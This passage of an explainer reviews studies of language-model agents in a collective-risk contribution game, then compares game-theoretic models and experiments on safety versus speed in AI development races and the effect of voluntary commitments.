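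The success rate also doesn't measure waste. Grok's groups always reached the target, typically in the sixth or seventh round, but each player then contributed an average of 13 more units that weren't needed.

### Did the models misunderstand the task?

The instructions said that the group's contributions "must" reach the target but didn't give players a goal, so a model could reasonably have treated reaching the target as its job. Huynh and colleagues tested this by rewording the instructions. Neutral language alone made little difference at zero risk for most models. When they added that only the player's own final cash mattered, average contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen. Much of the contribution at zero risk therefore seems to result from the instructions not stating a goal.

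However, stating the goal did not make most of the models adjust their contributions to the risk. Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from well below the fair share at 10% risk (7.7 units) to the fair share at 90% (20.1 units). The researchers tested only one wording of the goal, so others might have worked better.

Ignorance of the odds doesn't fully explain the payments either. In separate calls during some of the games with the original instructions, the researchers asked whether paying the fair share and succeeding, or paying nothing and failing, would give the higher average payoff. Claude and Gemini were almost always right, and GPT-5.6 Luna was right 84% of the time. Early and midway through the games with 10% risk, 97% of these three models' answers were that paying nothing was better, yet the players who gave those answers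 still paid about 20 units each. Extreme caution could explain this, but a habit of splitting the target equally seems a simpler explanation.

### One missed payment

Qwen3-235B's groups almost always failed, but for a different reason. The model contributed 2 units in 99% of its decisions in the first nine rounds, then nothing in 95% of its decisions in the last round. Its groups typically entered the last round with 108 units, exactly on course for the target of 120, and finished just short of it. Every group would have succeeded if each player had repeated its ninth-round contribution.

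This habit also made groups consisting mostly of another model miss the target. All-Gemini groups always reached it, but when a Qwen player replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. An exact split wastes nothing, but it fails if any player contributes less. Five players who contribute exactly their fair share put in 100 units, and a sixth who skips the last round puts in 18, so the group ends on 118, 2 units short, and everyone risks losing their savings. Groups of Claude or Grok usually still reached the target after the same replacement because they contributed more than they needed to.

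Between 41% and 100% of Qwen players skipped the last round, depending on the version of the instructions. This rate is therefore not a fixed trait of the model, and a developer who had tested only one version could easily have missed how unreliable the model was.

The models responded to the other players, though rarely in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues also placed one model in a group with five scripted players. Success was impossible when the scripted players always paid nothing, and certain when they always paid 4 units. The best choice in both cases was to pay nothing, but no model consistently did so. Some early payments make sense for a player who doesn't yet know what the others will do, but Qwen and Grok paid between 8 and 16 units per game after the outcome was settled, when paying no longer made sense. Poor arithmetic may partly explain this, because the models had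 to add up the fund themselves.

The instructions mattered even more in Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three models to write strategies as computer programs for a simpler game, in which each player either contributes or doesn't and at least half the group must contribute in each round. Across all the histories tested, the programs contributed 70% to 91% of the time when the instructions called for a collective attitude, depending on the model, and 19% to 24% when they called for a selfish one. Mostly selfish groups did worse as they grew larger. In simulations where users copied higher earners' choice of instructions, selfish instructions came to dominate, and groups of 64 achieved 23% of the possible improvement over the worst outcome, compared with 57% for groups of four.

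## Does an AI race work like a collective-risk dilemma?

In the collective-risk dilemma, even free riders want the group to reach its target. Developers racing to build AI may likewise all want to avoid a disaster, but they also want to beat one another. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known evolutionary model of such a race. Francisco Santos co-wrote both that paper and the 2011 theory of the collective-risk dilemma.

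In the basic version, two developers each need to complete W steps of work. In each round, a developer chooses Safe, which costs c and completes one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and completes s > 1 steps. The two share an income of b per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer who always plays Unsafe has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. Playing Unsafe half the time halves that probability. A developer who plays Unsafe also has a fixed chance in each round of being caught and earning nothing for that round.

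This race differs from the threshold game in three ways. First, the winner gets a prize, so an Unsafe developer takes something away from a Safe rival. Second, no target makes the whole group safe. Third, the risk is private, so playing Safe protects only the developer who does it. No published AI-race model appears to include a contribution target like the one in the 2008 game, although a 2026 model has a safety threshold that moves over time.

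### Two boundaries in a short race

A race is short, in this model, when the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the income b. In the main example B is 10,000, W is 100 and b is 4, so the prize is worth 100 per round and the income hardly matters. If each developer always plays the same way, its average earnings per round are roughly as follows:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
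| Developer plays Safe | B/2W | 0 |
| Developer plays Unsafe | (1 − p_r) × sB/W | (1 − p_r) × sB/2W |

The factor s appears because an Unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds and so earns the prize in less time. Two Safe developers do better than two Unsafe ones if 1 > s(1 − p_r), that is, if p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether Safe spreads is a separate matter. Developers tend to copy those who earn more, as in the models of the climate game, and Han and colleagues use risk dominance to predict the outcome. One strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to play either. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is more likely than the other to spread from a single newcomer to everyone. Safe is risk-dominant when its row of the table has the larger sum, which happens when 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or equivalently when p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

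With s = 1.5, the two boundaries for p_r are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers would earn more if they all played Safe, but imitation leads them to play Unsafe. At p_r = 0.6, for example, two Safe developers earn 50 each per round and two Unsafe ones earn 30 each, but an Unsafe developer facing a Safe one earns 60.

The race starts to resemble the threshold game once p_r passes 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 here. Safe is then the better reply to a Safe rival, but Unsafe is still the better reply to an Unsafe one. This creates a coordination barrier, because Safe spreads only if enough developers already play it. The share must exceed 82% at p_r = 0.7, 50% at 0.78 (the risk-dominance boundary) and 18% at 0.9. Above that share, Safe spreads to everyone, whereas contributing in the threshold game spreads only until the population reaches a stable mix of contributors and non-contributors.

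More competitors make safety harder to sustain. With five teams, one Unsafe team among four Safe ones wins the whole prize. The upper boundary rises to 0.94, while the lower one stays at 0.33. Reciprocity doesn't help in a short race, because a conditionally safe player, who starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move, loses the prize to an Unsafe rival in the first round.

Han and colleagues argue that below the lower boundary, regulation would reduce social welfare. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out any harm to users or the public. Their argument also depends on measuring earnings per round, which makes a prize more valuable if it arrives sooner. Over the whole race, ignoring the small income b, two Safe developers would each earn B/2 and two Unsafe ones would each earn (1 − p_r) × B/2, so safety would be better for the developers at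 any level of risk.

### What happens when the disaster is shared

The paper's supplement considers a disaster that also costs Safe rivals some or all of their earnings. A shared loss makes contributing worthwhile in the threshold game, but it does very little to encourage caution in a short race, because a Safe developer with an Unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little else to lose.

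In a long race, sharing the disaster makes Unsafe more common. The prize is now so distant that only the income per round matters. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, two Safe developers earn 1 each per round and two Unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p_r), so the developers are better off Safe only if p_r is above 0.5. Sharing doesn't move that boundary, but it raises the p_r at which Safe strategies become risk-dominant over Unsafe:

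| Strategy competing with always Unsafe | Private risk | Fully shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe (s = 1.5) | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Conditionally safe | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The reason is that one developer's restraint cannot avert a disaster caused by a rival. When the risk is private, a Safe developer escapes the consequences of a rival's recklessness, and sharing the risk removes that advantage. Sharing also adds no new reason to be careful, because a developer who plays Unsafe against a Safe rival was already risking its own earnings and gains nothing from sparing the rival's. In the threshold game, by contrast, a pivotal contribution averts a loss that the contributor would otherwise share with everyone else.

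Full sharing does create a target of sorts, but everybody has to play Safe to meet it, because a single Unsafe developer exposes the whole group. If half of all developers play Safe and they race in groups of five, one developer's choice is pivotal only when the other four are all Safe, which happens about 6% of the time. If three Safe developers out of five were enough, that choice would be pivotal 37.5% of the time.

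The figures for conditionally safe players need some caution because the private-risk formulas assign these players no chance of a disaster, even though they choose Unsafe in every round after the first against an Unsafe rival. If they bore the risk of their own Unsafe rounds, their boundary would be 0.5 even with private risk. The change for developers who always play Safe is smaller, but it is better evidence of the effect of sharing risk.

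Han and colleagues count the increase in Unsafe play as an improvement because, when risk is private, conditionally safe players spread even where developers would earn more by taking risks. That conclusion again leaves out the effects on everyone except the developers.

### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the private-risk race on 338 online participants, who played in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner, but not a loser, could then lose everything, with a probability equal to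 the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The data supported neither of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. Participants played Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played. (The researchers added the 10% condition later.)

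The design may partly explain the first result, because it made a little Unsafe play tempting in every condition. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who plays Unsafe in a single round wins the whole prize instead of half. The race lasts at least five rounds, so that one round carries a risk of at most 18%, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants responded to their rivals. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

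The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when first-round choices were left out (p = 0.11). Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these correlations after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. Showing whether people hold back to protect each other would also require an experiment with a shared disaster.

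Language models differ widely from one another in this game, but each one varies less than people do. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how often players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The averages for seven models ranged from 17% to 83%, and each model kept to a fairly narrow range. People averaged 56%, but individual rates covered almost the whole scale from 0% to 100%. In a separate test, a small model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, so a model's choices may not reflect an understanding of the game.

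### Can a shared catastrophe restrain competitors?

Two recent economic models give nearly opposite answers. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Two developers are each deciding whether to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of intellectual work. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and is worth V to the developer who deploys it. Otherwise both developers suffer a loss of D. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

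- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the first developer;
- −(1 − π)D for the other.

The catastrophe term is the same whether a developer goes first or the other one does, so it cancels out when the developer compares the two outcomes. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose π is one half, V is 5, I is 1 and D is 10. The developer who goes first then expects to lose 3.5, and the other expects to lose 5. Each would therefore rather go first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling D makes both outcomes worse by 5 and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

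Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region", which grows as D increases. If developers also believe their own system would be safer than their rival's, a larger catastrophe gives them a stronger reason to go first.

The cancellation depends on assuming that if one developer doesn't deploy, its rival will. A developer who expected the rival to wait would compare a loss of 3.5 with no loss. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first.

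*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, and each can see and respond to the other's progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g, while a firm developing at full speed advances at speed 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may increase with the firm's distance from the threshold.

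A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival is going to race anyway, a firm's own racing adds (1 − g)α to its growth. These two numbers are the boundaries for the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes once the firms are racing. (If the hazard rises during the race, the model uses a constant rate that makes racing equally valuable.)

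With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and firms cannot sustain pacing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the circumstances is not.

The middle range resembles the threshold game, since both firms would prefer the safe equilibrium but neither can reach it alone.

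Three assumptions explain most of the disagreement between the models. First, a developer who holds back in Tan's model cannot reduce the danger, because the rival will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the leading firm's capability, so the leader can reduce it for both firms by slowing down. Second, deployment in Tan's model is a single, irreversible step, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can resume racing if a rival speeds up. Third, the loser in Tan's model gets little or nothing even if all goes well, while both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits that they want to protect.

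Tan's model therefore seems better suited to a final decision to deploy, and Fudenberg and Koh's to the years of development before it. But pacing also requires a lot of information. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. They also assume that firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, which may matter a great deal, given how badly Barrett and Dannenberg's groups did when the target was uncertain.

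### Voluntary commitments

One remedy is for developers to commit to playing Safe before the race starts. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added this option to the short race with private risk. The commitment holds only if both developers accept it. If one then plays Unsafe, the other or an outside institution can slow it down. In the main example, this cuts the violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than a developer playing Safe. Developers who never commit aren't punished, but those willing to commit play Unsafe against them, so refusing doesn't give them an easy win.

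In the simulations, this led developers to play mostly Safe when that left them better off and mostly Unsafe when taking risks did. Punishing every Unsafe developer also suppressed risk-taking that benefited the developers. Commitments worked less well when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, and some developers then promised to play Safe but broke their promise.

Letting developers refuse to commit is easier to defend when the risk falls only on the developer who takes it. If a disaster would hit everyone, a developer who openly refuses still endangers those who committed, and they cannot protect themselves by playing Unsafe in response. The model also includes only two developers at a time, so it does not cover the case where most of an industry commits and one firm stays out.

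Economic models differ on how much one firm's promise can achieve. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

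Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. In this model, three labs race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The 18 months and 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the results illustrate incentives and do not forecast risk.

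Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, audits can make development safer, but they don't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.
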